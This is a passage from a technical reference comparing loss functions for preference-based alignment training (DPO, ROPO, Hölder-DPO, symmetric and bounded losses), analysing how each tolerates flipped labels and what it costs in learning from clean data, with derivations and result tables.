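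This separates rewards that the 0-1 loss can't. If annotators compare the responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 10 equally often and follow Bradley-Terry, then both the true reward and the distorted 0, 9.9, 10 contradict 9.0% of the labels. Over pairs of comparisons, with ties counted as half, the true reward gets 97.0% of the sums right and the distorted one 91.0%. Most contradicted labels come from the comparison of the middle and worst responses. The distorted reward gives that pair a gap of 9.9, when the labels show it to be the closest of the three. (These figures were calculated for this reference.)

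With only three responses, rewards of 0, 4 and 10 would score as well as the true ones, since their gaps have the same order. More responses rule out more of these alternatives, because gaps must add up. Over a rich enough set of responses, the only distortion that preserves the order of the gaps and keeps them additive is multiplying them all by one constant. Kallus proves that maximizing the objective then recovers the gaps up to that constant. The constant doesn't matter if the developer sets a limit on the KL divergence instead of fixing β, and adjusts β after training until the policy reaches that limit.

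Random flips turn a winning probability of σ(Δ) into ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), which is still an increasing function of the gap Δ, so an unknown link can account for them. In principle, a developer can therefore tolerate random flips and keep the relative gaps. This wouldn't work if some kinds of pairs were flipped more often than others, because the link would no longer be the same for all pairs.

In practice, this count needs a smooth stand-in too. Kallus uses the logistic loss of the summed margins,

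log(1 + exp(−sᵢ − sⱼ)),

and calls the result pairs-of-pairs DPO. This brings back much of the logistic loss's sensitivity. If the better response leads by m in every pair and 20% of labels flip, both labels are correct in 64% of the sums and both wrong in 4%, and the rest cancel. The pulls balance where exp(2m) = 16, which gives m = 1.39, exactly as for DPO (calculated for this reference). Kallus warns that the theorem about the exact count doesn't carry over directly. On a worst-case bound, cutting the policy's error in half could require reducing the excess logistic loss by a factor of 16.

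Kallus tested the methods on simulated preferences with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. The link between reward gap and win probability was the average of two steep logistic curves, shifted apart by an adjustable amount. At the largest shift, a response wins 56% of the time if its reward is higher by 1 and 94% of the time if its reward is higher by 2 (our calculation), so small differences in reward barely affect the choice and larger ones almost settle it. With no shift, DPO and Kallus's methods all did well. As the shift grew, DPO's expected reward fell. Pairs-of-pairs DPO tolerated small shifts, but its expected reward also fell at larger ones. The method that did best at every shift estimates the link during training by regressing the labels on the model's margins.

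A second experiment tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts, using another model's scores as the true rewards. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from the logistic one. Pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the new methods, while the one that had performed best in the simulation was noisier. Because each setting had only four runs, Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively.

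### Close preferences become certainties

Symmetric losses discard this information about gaps. For the sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses, Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that the best score for a single case depends only on whether the probability of one label is above or below one half, so the probability can't be recovered from the score. They conclude that these losses are poorly suited to tasks that need a measure of confidence, such as deciding when to withhold a prediction.

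Liang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for preferences. Their Theorem 3.4 shows that a model that minimizes the sigmoid term of ROPO assigns a response a probability of 100% if its Bradley-Terry probability is above 50%, and 0% otherwise. A 60/40 preference therefore becomes 100/0 at any flip rate below 50%. They present this as an advantage because flips don't change the result, whereas the logistic loss would turn 60% into 54% with 30% flips. But 54% is much closer to 60% than 100% is.

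Real training stops before the margins become infinite, so they retain some information about preference strength. With the sigmoid loss, the expected gradient at a given margin is proportional to 2P − 1, where P is the share of labels that favor the leading response. Suppose two pairs start at a margin of zero and their margins can change independently. When a 99/1 pair reaches a margin of 4, a 60/40 pair has reached 2.15, which corresponds to a probability of 90% (calculated for this reference). The correct Bradley-Terry margins would be 4.60 and 0.41. The weaker preference still gets the smaller margin, but the sizes of both margins depend on how long training ran.

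With such margins in the reward model, reinforcement learning moves the policy almost as far from the reference for a trivial difference as for an important one, and the KL penalty no longer balances the benefit of a change against its size. Changing β doesn't solve this, because it rescales all the margins by the same factor. Nishimori and colleagues accept that symmetric losses don't recover reward magnitudes and base their argument on the order alone.

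If a 60/40 split reflects two groups of users with different tastes, the all-or-nothing solution removes the minority's preference. The same problem affects data filtering. Liang and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.5) that the sigmoid term gives a flipped pair a higher loss than a clean one as long as the model is within 50 percentage points of its optimum on both, so ROPO filters out the pairs with the highest losses. But a label that accurately records the minority's taste has the same high loss as a mistaken one, so the filter would discard both.

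Liang and colleagues suggest that DPO's softer probabilities might help avoid discrimination against minorities, and give this as one reason for keeping a small share of the logistic loss in ROPO. How much that helps depends on β. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the logistic loss learns a 60/40 preference exactly, the odds between them become 1.5^(1/β). For β = 1, the tuned model chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. For β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are 58 to 1, so even a model trained with the logistic loss chooses the minority's response only 1.7% of the time (calculated for this report). Its implicit reward still contains the 60/40 split, though, and a developer could recover it by raising β afterwards.

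## Which losses lie between the logistic and the symmetric ones?

The sigmoid loss tolerates flipped labels better than the logistic loss but loses the strength of a preference, which the logistic loss preserves. Since 2018, researchers in image classification have proposed losses between these two, and some of the same formulas now appear in preference learning under other names.

The losses are easiest to compare in terms of p = σ(z), the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The logistic loss, −log p, has a gradient weight of 1 − p, and the sigmoid loss, 1 − p, multiplies this weight by p. Most of the losses between these two apply the factor p only partly.

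### Generalized and symmetric cross entropy

In classification, the logistic loss is usually called cross entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross entropy, from 2018, is

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross entropy equals the sigmoid loss at q = 1 and approaches the logistic loss, −log p, as q approaches 0, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. It is bounded by 1/q for every positive q. For a label with a probability of 5%, the logistic loss is 3.00, the sigmoid loss is 0.95, and generalized cross entropy with q = 0.5 is 1.55.

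Since p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), the gradient weight is

p^(q−1) × p(1 − p) = p^q (1 − p).

This weight is largest at p = q/(1 + q). For q = 0.5, that is a probability of one third, or a margin of −0.69. Labels that the model mildly contradicts therefore get the most weight, and the weight shrinks as the contradiction gets stronger.

If the model scores the better response higher by a margin m, a flipped copy of the pair has exp((1 − q)m) times the weight of a correct copy. At m = 4, this ratio is 55 for the logistic loss (q = 0), 7.4 for q = 0.5 and 1 for the sigmoid loss (q = 1). With 20% of labels flipped, the total weights of flipped and correct copies are equal at m = 1.39/(1 − q). This balance point is 1.39 for the logistic loss and 2.77 for q = 0.5, and the sigmoid loss has none.

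The choice of q also determines how much the loss exaggerates preferences. If a response wins with odds of P to 1 − P in the data, the best fit raises those odds to the power 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.5, a 60/40 preference becomes 69/31 and an 80/20 preference becomes 94/6. (We made these calculations, from the gradient weight on, for this reference.)

Another compromise is to add the two losses. Symmetric cross entropy, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds ordinary cross entropy to a reversed version in which the label and the prediction swap places. Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that the reversed term is a multiple of the mean absolute error, so for two responses the total is a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses. Despite its name, it isn't a symmetric loss, because the sum of the losses for a label and its opposite still depends on the margin through the logistic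 part.

Feng and colleagues cut off the Taylor series of the logistic loss instead:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

The first term alone is the sigmoid loss. By our calculation, the gradient weight with t terms is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^t). This weight approaches zero as p approaches zero for any finite t, but Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that the loss is symmetric only for t = 1.

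### Normalized and active-passive losses

Ma and colleagues found in 2020 that one can make any loss symmetric by dividing it by its sum over all possible labels. For two responses this gives

ℓ(z)/(ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)).

After normalization, the values for a label and its opposite always add up to 1. Normalizing the logistic loss changes its weight from 0.982 to 0.006 at a margin of −4, and from 0.018 to 0.006 at a margin of 4 (calculated for this reference). Ma and colleagues observed that their normalized losses often underfit the data, so they proposed adding an "active" robust loss, which acts directly only on the labelled class, to a "passive" one, which also explicitly lowers the probabilities of the other classes. The sum of two symmetric losses is also symmetric.

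The distinction between active and passive losses matters when there are many classes. With only two responses, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount, so a combination of an active and a passive loss is just another function of the margin.

### Mixing two symmetric losses

Lemire Paquin and colleagues mix the unhinged loss with the sigmoid loss. Both are symmetric, so the theorem about random flips holds for every mixture.

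Their first mixture is SGCE, which they get by subtracting from generalized cross entropy its average over all labels. For two responses this leaves

((1 − p)^q − p^q)/(2q).

By our calculation, the gradient weight is (p^q(1 − p) + (1 − p)^q p)/2. It equals the sigmoid weight at q = 1 and approaches a constant ½, which gives an unhinged loss, as q approaches 0. For q between 0 and 1, the weight falls to zero at large margins, but more slowly than the sigmoid weight. At q = 0.5 and a margin of 4 or −4, it is 0.075, compared with 0.018 for the sigmoid weight.

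The other mixture, α-MAE, is a weighted sum of the unhinged loss and the mean absolute error. For two responses, their formula becomes

−(1 − α)z/2 + 2α(1 − p),

with a gradient weight of (1 − α)/2 + 2αp(1 − p). Whatever α is, the weight at zero is ½, so α controls only how fast it falls on either side. For α below 1 the weight never drops below (1 − α)/2, and the loss has no lower limit.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues also try values of α above 1, up to 4. This would be risky for two responses, because we calculate that with α = 2 the gradient changes direction at margins of about −1.76 and 1.76. Training would then push a pair with a margin of −3 still further from its label. In their experiments, they rescale the scores of all classes to a vector of length 1. With two responses, this would keep every margin between −1.41 and 1.41, avoiding the problem for α = 2. Preference training doesn't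 normally limit margins, so it would need a limit to use an α above 1.

The table compares the losses on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It shows the average accuracy over three runs with random errors in 40% or 80% of the training labels.

| Loss | 40% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (cross entropy) | 69.7% | 32.6% |
| Generalized cross entropy | 74.3% | 39.9% |
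| Symmetric cross entropy | 87.9% | 22.4% |
| Normalized cross entropy + reverse cross entropy | 86.0% | 55.5% |
| Mean absolute error | 84.3% | 47.9% |
| Unhinged | 86.2% | 50.5% |
| SGCE | 87.6% | 61.1% |
| α-MAE | 88.2% | 62.1% |

At both noise levels, SGCE and α-MAE did better than either of the losses they mix. Symmetric cross entropy was nearly the best at 40% and the worst at 80%, even though Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the settings at the 80% level. With ten classes, the correct label is still the most common at 80% noise, appearing 20% of the time against about 9% for each wrong one, but the same error rate would be hopeless for preference pairs because most of them would be labeled the wrong way round.

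The differences were smaller when the label mistakes came from human annotators. On CIFAR-100N, an image dataset with 100 classes, α-MAE reached 59.4%, SGCE 56.3% and the unhinged loss 54.3%.

### ROPO's loss

In preference learning, Liang and colleagues arrived at a compromise by designing the gradient weight first. They wanted a weight that stops growing when the model strongly contradicts the label. So they multiplied the logistic weight by a factor that is large when the model agrees with the label:

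w(z) = 4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−z) × (1 + α σ(z)).

Here α is a setting of at least 1, unrelated to the one in α-MAE. The constant in front makes the largest weight exactly 1. Multiplying out the rest gives

σ(−z) + α σ(z)σ(−z),

which is the logistic weight plus α times the sigmoid weight. A loss with this slope is therefore

4α/(1 + α)² × (logistic loss + α × sigmoid loss).

ROPO's loss for a pair has the same form as symmetric cross entropy. In the main experiments α is 14, so the sigmoid part has 14 times the weight of the logistic part.

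At large negative margins, however, the sigmoid part has almost no slope left. As z falls, σ(−z) approaches 1 and σ(z) approaches 0, so the weight approaches

4α/(1 + α)² = 56/225 ≈ 0.249.

Liang and colleagues chose α from 6, 14 and 30. As the model contradicts a label more strongly, the label's weight approaches about ½, ¼ or ⅛ of the maximum, respectively. With α = 14, the weight at a margin of −4 is 0.306, and the small logistic part supplies 80% of it. Because the weight never falls to zero, the loss is neither bounded nor redescending.

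ROPO's loss isn't symmetric either, so random flips change what a model learns from it. We calculated the size of this change for a model that can fit each pair separately. If a response would win 90% of comparisons, a model trained with ROPO's loss learns a win probability of 99.2% without flips and 96.5% when 20% of labels are flipped. With DPO, the probability would fall from 90% to 74%, so ROPO reduces the shift from 16 points to less than 3.

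For close preferences, however, flips shift the result more under ROPO than under DPO. Under ROPO, a 60% preference becomes 88% without flips and 75% when 30% of labels are flipped, a drop of 13 points. Under DPO it drops 6 points, from 60% to 54%. Liang and colleagues' theorem that flips don't move the optimum applies only to the sigmoid term, not to the loss they train with. In both examples, though, the right response keeps a larger lead under ROPO than under DPO.

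### Influence functions and the redescending property

In robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data is bad, a standard measure of an outlier's effect is the influence function. It describes how an estimate changes when a tiny share of the data is contaminated. If somebody types one number wrongly, the average moves in proportion to the size of the error, while the median moves by a limited amount, however large the error is. Some estimators ignore a number entirely once it is far enough from the rest. Statisticians call these redescending, because the influence of an outlier first rises with its distance and then falls back to zero.

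Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply this idea to DPO. Let θ(ε) be the best parameters when a share ε of the data consists of flipped pairs. At the optimum, the average gradient is zero:

(1 − ε) × (gradient on clean data) + ε × (gradient on flipped pairs) = 0.

Differentiating this at ε = 0 gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ × (gradient on flipped pairs),

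where H, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, doesn't depend on the flipped pairs. The influence of a flipped pair is therefore proportional to its own gradient, which is the gradient weight times the gradient of the margin. If the gradient of the margin stays limited, influence falls to zero whenever the weight does.

Fujisawa and colleagues call a training objective robust if the influence vanishes as the reward of the response labelled worse grows without limit, so that z goes to minus infinity. DPO is not robust in this sense because its weight approaches 1. The label "bounded" for DPO in their table refers to its influence, not to its loss.

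The derivation requires a finite optimum at which H is positive definite, meaning the clean loss curves upward in every direction. A symmetric loss may not have such an optimum. The influence function also describes only the effect of a very small amount of contamination. To extend their conclusions to heavy noise, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that near the clean optimum, the average of p^γ over flipped labels is close to zero, where γ is a positive parameter of their method. This is plausible for clear-cut pairs, but not for close ones. If a response wins 60% of comparisons, a flipped label has p = 0.4. With γ = 2, its p^γ is 0.16, compared with 0.36 for a correct label.

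### Hölder-DPO

DPO can be seen as matching the model's probabilities to the recorded data, with the KL divergence as the measure of mismatch. Fujisawa and colleagues replace that measure with one from a family called Hölder divergences, and name the result Hölder-DPO. At γ = 0 it is ordinary DPO. For positive γ, they prove that the influence of a flipped pair has the weight

p^γ (1 − p).

This weight is the same as in generalized cross entropy with q = γ, except that γ may exceed 1. The weight goes to zero as p goes to zero, so the method is redescending.

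The exact objective contains an integral over all possible preference data, which nobody can compute. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with an average over the training pairs and describe this as a coarse approximation. The loss they actually minimize, their Equation 12, assigns each pair

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ).

The approximation in Equation 12 changes the weight because its second term is also evaluated on the flipped pairs, whereas the integral in the exact objective doesn't depend on which labels are flipped. Differentiating Equation 12 gives a weight of γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)², which has one more factor of 1 − p than the weight in the theorem but still goes to zero as p does.

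Fujisawa and colleagues use γ = 2 by default, for which the loss is −3p² + 2p³. A flip replaces p with 1 − p, and

−3(1 − p)² + 2(1 − p)³ = −1 + 3p² − 2p³.

The losses for a label and its opposite therefore always add up to −1. At its default setting, Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss, bounded between −1 and 0. (These calculations were made for this reference.)

The theorem about symmetric losses therefore guarantees that the default version tolerates random flips at any rate below one half, without assuming that flipped labels have tiny probabilities.

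The guarantee holds only at γ = 2. At a lead of m, a flipped copy has exp((2 − γ)m) times the weight of a correct copy. At γ = 1, this ratio is the same as for the logistic loss, and Equation 12 becomes (1 − p)² − 1, the squared error of the probability minus a constant. Its best fit reproduces the recorded frequencies, as DPO's does. The squared error is nevertheless redescending, because its weight of 2p(1 − p)² approaches zero for the most extreme contradictions. Ordinary random flips can therefore distort the fit even when a loss gives extreme contradictions almost no weight.

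The symmetry at γ = 2 comes from the approximation. The integral covers each pair under both possible labels, but the average over training pairs includes only the recorded one. Including both would add 2(1 − p)³, and the loss would become

−3p² + 2p³ + 2(1 − p)³ = 3(1 − p)² − 1,

which is again a squared error. It would preserve the strength of preferences but lose the exact tolerance of random flips. As printed, Equation 12 does the opposite and, like the sigmoid loss, turns a 60/40 preference into a certainty.

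This also affects Hölder-DPO's estimate of how many labels are wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues add a scaling factor to the model and show that its best value should be close to the share of clean data. For γ = 2, their formula simplifies to

estimated noise = 1 − (average of p) × (average of p²)/(average of p³).

If the model is certain about every pair, this equals the share of labels that it contradicts. Suppose that no annotator ever slips and that every pair is a genuine 60/40 choice. A model trained to certainty would contradict 40% of the labels, so the formula would report 40% noise. (The simplification and the example are ours.)

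### Did any earlier method redescend?

Fujisawa and colleagues state in their abstract that no existing alignment method has the redescending property, but their theorem covers only five methods: DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024. The appendix has proofs for these five but no heading for the sigmoid loss.

The sigmoid loss's weight, σ(z)σ(−z), also falls to zero as z goes to minus infinity. By the same argument, the loss is therefore redescending under the same conditions on the optimum and the gradient of the margin. This also holds for generalized cross entropy with any positive q. The ramp loss has zero slope below a margin of −1.

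These losses were known in classification, but a claim about alignment methods is narrower. ROPO used the sigmoid loss in 2024, though only together with a logistic term that keeps the weight from vanishing. Nishimori and colleagues' SymPO, which allows the sigmoid loss on its own, dates from May 2025, the same month as Hölder-DPO, so one could hardly expect Fujisawa and colleagues to cover it.

Dr. DPO is a more serious problem for the claim. Fujisawa and colleagues report that its influence approaches a nonzero constant, as DPO's does. But they print its objective as

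−β′ log(average of p^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a positive setting. Because the logarithm always increases, minimizing this means making the average of p^(1/β′) as large as possible. Minimizing generalized cross entropy with q = 1/β′ does exactly the same. At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO therefore has the same optimum as the sigmoid loss. The weight of one pair is p^(1/β′)(1 − p) divided by the average of p^(1/β′), and it falls to zero when that pair's p does and the average doesn't. By our calculation, then, the printed objective is redescending, contrary to the theorem.

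In practice, a developer computes the average over one batch of pairs. If a batch has only one pair, the average cancels the factor p^(1/β′) and leaves DPO's weight of 1 − p. Dr. DPO's protection therefore depends on having enough well-ranked pairs in each batch.

### The weights side by side

The table below gives the gradient weights, calculated for this reference. The overall scale of the weights in a row matters little, because a different learning rate can compensate for it. The balance points assume that 20% of the preference labels are flipped.

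| Loss | z = −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Balance point | Redescending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 1.39 | No |
| Symmetric cross entropy, equal parts | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.750 | 0.466 | 0.036 | 1.89 | No |
| Generalized cross entropy, q = 0.5 | 0.132 | 0.379 | 0.354 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 2.77 | Yes |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.306 | 0.867 | 0.996 | 0.752 | 0.066 | 3.81 | No |
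| Sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.018 | None | Yes |
| Normalized logistic | 0.006 | 0.220 | 0.361 | 0.220 | 0.006 | None | Yes |
| SGCE, q = 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.305 | 0.354 | 0.305 | 0.075 | None | Yes |
| α-MAE, α = 0.5 | 0.268 | 0.447 | 0.500 | 0.447 | 0.268 | None | No |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.232 | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.002 | None | Yes |

ROPO's balance point is further out than that of generalized cross entropy with q = 0.5, even though ROPO isn't redescending. With random flips, the balance depends on the ratio of the weight at −m to the weight at m, and ROPO's large sigmoid part keeps that ratio low at moderate margins. Redescending matters more for pairs whose margin is already very negative. At a margin of −8, generalized cross entropy gives a pair a weight of 0.018, while ROPO gives it 0.25.

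Hölder-DPO concentrates its weight most strongly on undecided pairs. At a margin of 4 or −4, its weight is about 1/200 of its value at zero, compared with 1/14 for the sigmoid loss. It therefore gives the least weight to labels that the model confidently contradicts, but it is also the slowest to correct the model's confident mistakes.

A loss can also combine the pairs before it applies the logarithm. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, do this to train robot control policies from human comparisons. Each comparison contributes a "vote" of σ(z), and the developer sets a threshold T for the number of labels expected to be correct. With V as the sum of the votes and the temperature set to 1, the loss is −log σ(V − T). The weight of each comparison is then

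σ(T − V) × σ(z)σ(−z),

by our calculation. This is the sigmoid weight times a factor that is the same for every comparison. With 100 comparisons and a threshold of 70, the factor is 0.993 when the votes add up to 65 and 0.007 when they add up to 75. The loss is lowest where the total sigmoid loss is lowest, so the threshold doesn't change the optimum. It nearly stops training once the model agrees with enough labels, which leaves less opportunity to memorize the rest.

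## Why do bounded losses learn less from clean labels?

When every label is correct, the model is wrong on every pair whose label contradicts it, and the sigmoid and ramp losses give these pairs little weight. At a margin of −4, the sigmoid loss gives a pair about 1/56 of the weight that the logistic loss gives it.

Suppose that a pair's margin can change independently and grows at a rate equal to its gradient weight. The table shows how long the margin would take to rise to zero, where the model stops preferring the worse response (calculated for this reference).

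| Starting margin | −0.5 | −4 | −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0.9 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Sigmoid loss | 2.0 | 63 | 2,997 |
| Ramp loss | 1.0 | Never | Never |

The time needed to correct a mistake grows roughly in proportion to its size with the logistic loss, but exponentially with the sigmoid loss. A run of 20 time units would correct margins as low as −19 with the logistic loss, but only as low as −2.7 with the sigmoid loss.

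A real model uses the same parameters for every pair, so training on easier pairs may correct a hard one that resembles them. Pairs that go against a common pattern are less likely to be corrected this way. If the better answer is usually the longer one, the model may learn to score longer answers higher, which gives a large negative margin to any pair where the short answer is much better. The sigmoid loss then has almost no gradient on that pair, just as it would on a pair with a flipped label.

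### The starting point and β matter more

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the logistic loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent moves toward the same solution from any starting point. The sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex, so the solution can depend on the starting point.

In an example made for this reference, the reward is a weight w times a response's length, and all four labels are correct. The better response is 10 units longer in one pair and 1 unit shorter in each of the other three. A negative w ranks those three pairs correctly, and the sigmoid loss is lowest when w is very negative. But at w = 0 the first pair has the largest effect on the gradient because its length difference is so large, so gradient descent from there stops at w = 0.24, where only that pair is ranked correctly. It would reach the better ranking if it started anywhere below −0.24, but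 DPO always starts with margins of zero, which corresponds to w = 0 here. Training with the logistic loss does no better in this example, since it settles at w = 0.16 from every starting point, but training with the sigmoid loss misses a better solution that it could have reached from a different start.

β also determines how easily a pair gets stuck. Suppose early training lowers the log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses by 20 relative to the reference model, which is only 0.2 per token over 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, the margin is −2 and the sigmoid weight is 0.105. With β = 0.5, the margin is −10 and the sigmoid weight is 0.00005. The logistic weight is at least 0.88 in both cases (our calculations).

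### Rare upsets contain information

If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, minimizing the logistic loss is maximum likelihood estimation. By a classical result in statistics, no other regular method estimates the rewards more precisely from the same large set of comparisons.

Bounded losses lose precision because they give little weight to upsets, the comparisons in which a much worse response wins. Suppose only the scale of the rewards is unknown, and the true margin is 1 in half of the comparisons and 4 in the other half. At a margin of 4, the worse response wins 1.8% of the time, but the frequency of these upsets depends strongly on the scale, so the comparisons with a margin of 4 contain 59% of the information about the scale.

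The squared error of the probability, (1 − p)², is a bounded loss that recovers the correct probabilities given unlimited data. Relative to their influence under the logistic loss, comparisons with a margin of 4 have about an eleventh of the influence of those with a margin of 1. The squared error needs 1.9 times as many comparisons as the logistic loss to estimate the scale equally well. (We calculated these figures for this reference.) The sigmoid loss can't estimate the scale, because minimizing it makes the margins grow without limit.

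The disadvantage of bounded losses is smaller if only the order of the responses matters, and it can disappear. For example, when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the length-limited unhinged loss ranks responses by their share of wins, as the logistic loss does.

The logistic loss also stops being maximum likelihood as soon as some labels flip at random. With flip rate ε, the likelihood of a recorded label is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z), so the most efficient loss becomes

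−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)).

This loss is bounded above by −log ε. At a margin of −4, its gradient weight is 0.98 with no flipped labels, 0.63 with 1% flipped and 0.05 with 20% flipped (calculated for this reference). So even a few flips justify giving less weight to strongly contradicted labels, but a 1% flip rate doesn't justify a weight as low as the sigmoid loss's 0.018.

Using this loss requires knowing ε, and it may not prevent memorization. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) discuss its multiclass version, forward correction, in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. They point out that if a network can memorize every label, forward correction has the same solution as ordinary cross entropy, in which the network is certain of every recorded label.

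### How large was the cost in classification?

Researchers have mainly used the mean absolute error, which for two classes is twice the sigmoid loss, to measure how much less bounded losses learn from clean labels. In 2017, Ghosh and colleagues obtained the following accuracies without label noise, averaged over six runs.

| Dataset | Classes | Cross entropy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
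| IMDb film reviews | 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 10 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | 20 | 80.1% | 78.9% |
| Reuters newswire | 46 | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| Reuters RCV1 news articles | 50 | 91.3% | 87.3% |

Only RCV1 shows a substantial cost. The mean absolute error even did better on the newswire data, which has almost as many classes.

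A year later, Zhang and Sabuncu found a much larger disadvantage on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. They trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on clean labels. Its best test accuracy in 2,000 epochs was 38.3% with the mean absolute error, while with cross entropy it reached 39.9% after 7 epochs. In a separate experiment with 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 15.8% with the mean absolute error and 58.7% with cross entropy. Although the mean absolute error was supposed to tolerate noise, the network trained with it did far worse on noisy data because it had barely learned the task.

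Zhang and Sabuncu explained that the mean absolute error treats every example equally, whereas cross entropy concentrates on difficult ones. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, showed that this equal treatment depends on how one measures the gradient. The mean absolute error's gradient is constant with respect to the label's probability p. But a network computes p from scores, and this conversion multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p). The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore largest for examples of moderate difficulty and almost zero for those with p near 0 or 1.

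This explains why many classes are a problem. An untrained network gives each of 100 classes a probability of about 1%, so nearly every example begins in the flat part of the loss. In Ou and Zhang's test on clean CIFAR-100 labels, a network trained with mean absolute error reached 9.9% accuracy on test images and only 10.3% on training images, so it was failing to fit its data. With cross entropy, the accuracies were 71.0% and 99.97%. By their estimate, the average weight over the run was about 300 times smaller with mean absolute error. On CIFAR-10, it was only about 11 times smaller, and the test accuracies were close, at 91.9% with mean absolute error and 93.0% with cross entropy.

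Small gradients may not be the only cause. Zhang and Sabuncu's 2,000-epoch run used Adam, an optimizer that largely compensates for the overall size of the gradients, and the result was still poor. Adam doesn't change the relative weights of examples within a batch, so the hardest ones still have little influence.

More recent results suggest that the symmetry condition itself lowers accuracy much less. Lemire Paquin and colleagues report these accuracies on clean labels, averaged over three runs.

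| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross entropy | 93.5% | 77.3% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8% | 16.7% |
| Generalized cross entropy | 93.5% | 61.4% |
| Symmetric cross entropy | 93.0% | 76.4% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 74.7% |
| SGCE | 93.1% | 74.6% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 74.0% |

The mean absolute error, the unhinged loss, SGCE and α-MAE are all symmetric, but only the mean absolute error collapses on CIFAR-100. The unhinged loss, whose gradient doesn't fade, comes within 3 points of cross entropy. The collapse therefore seems to come from fading gradients rather than from symmetry.

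The remaining gaps may partly reflect the settings, which Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned at 80% noise. This probably lowered the score of generalized cross entropy, which trailed cross entropy by 16 points in their experiment but by less than 1 point in Ou and Zhang's.

### Two responses instead of many classes

If a model starts by giving k classes equal probability, the mean absolute error's initial weight is proportional to (1/k)(1 − 1/k). The values below, calculated for this reference, omit the loss's constant factor of 2. Without that factor, the mean absolute error is the sigmoid loss when k = 2.

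| Number of classes | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, initial weight | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| As a share of its maximum | 100% | 36% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Cross entropy, initial weight | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

In practice, a new network's scores differ at random, which lowers the initial weight further. Ou and Zhang approximate the average starting margin for 100 classes as about −5.1, where the weight is 0.006.

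A preference pair has only two possible labels, and DPO starts at a margin of zero, where the sigmoid weight is at its peak. By our calculation, under the same assumptions as before, the margin of a correctly labelled pair takes 58 units of time to go from 0 to 4 with the logistic loss and 63 with the sigmoid loss. The severe underfitting seen on CIFAR-100 therefore may not recur with preference pairs. The equal accuracies on the IMDb reviews, also a two-class problem, fit this prediction, as do Nishimori and colleagues' tests on preference data without added flips, in which the sigmoid loss did no worse than DPO.

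The other problems remain, however. Early training can still push hard pairs to large negative margins, where a good starting point no longer helps them. When a developer continues training an existing reward model, the margins don't start at zero, so the model's confident mistakes have small sigmoid weights from the first step.

Having only two labels also stops the mean absolute error from giving correct labels more weight than wrong ones. If a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly, a correct label has a weight of 0.09 and a wrong one 0.011. With two classes, the wrong label has a probability of 10%, so its weight is also 0.09 (calculated for this reference). On CIFAR-10 with uniformly random label errors, Ou and Zhang found that correctly labelled images had, on average, more than three times the weight of mislabelled ones with the mean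 absolute error, but less weight than mislabelled ones with cross entropy. With preference pairs, the sigmoid loss gives a correct label and its flipped copy equal weights, so good results on noisy images may overstate how well it handles noisy preferences.

### Remedies and their limits

Ou and Zhang corrected the poor start by rescaling the margin before computing the weight. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy with mean absolute error from 3.7% to 71.0% when the labels were clean, and from 1.3% to 60.6% when they had 40% random errors. On a 400-class subset of WebVision, a dataset of web images, accuracy rose from 0.25%, the rate expected from guessing, to 71.9%. Cross entropy reached 70.2% on the same subset, though each WebVision result comes from a single run.

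They also tried adding a constant to the margin, which helped less. For preference pairs, multiplying the margin by a constant keeps the loss symmetric, while adding one generally doesn't. In DPO, changing β multiplies the margin, so developers can already apply this remedy. Nishimori and colleagues used β = 0.1 for every method, so their comparison doesn't show how much tuning β separately for each loss would help.

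Mixed losses keep some of the logistic loss's gradient on hard pairs, but they also give flipped labels more influence than bounded losses do. Researchers have tried several mixed losses on preference data, including ROPO's.

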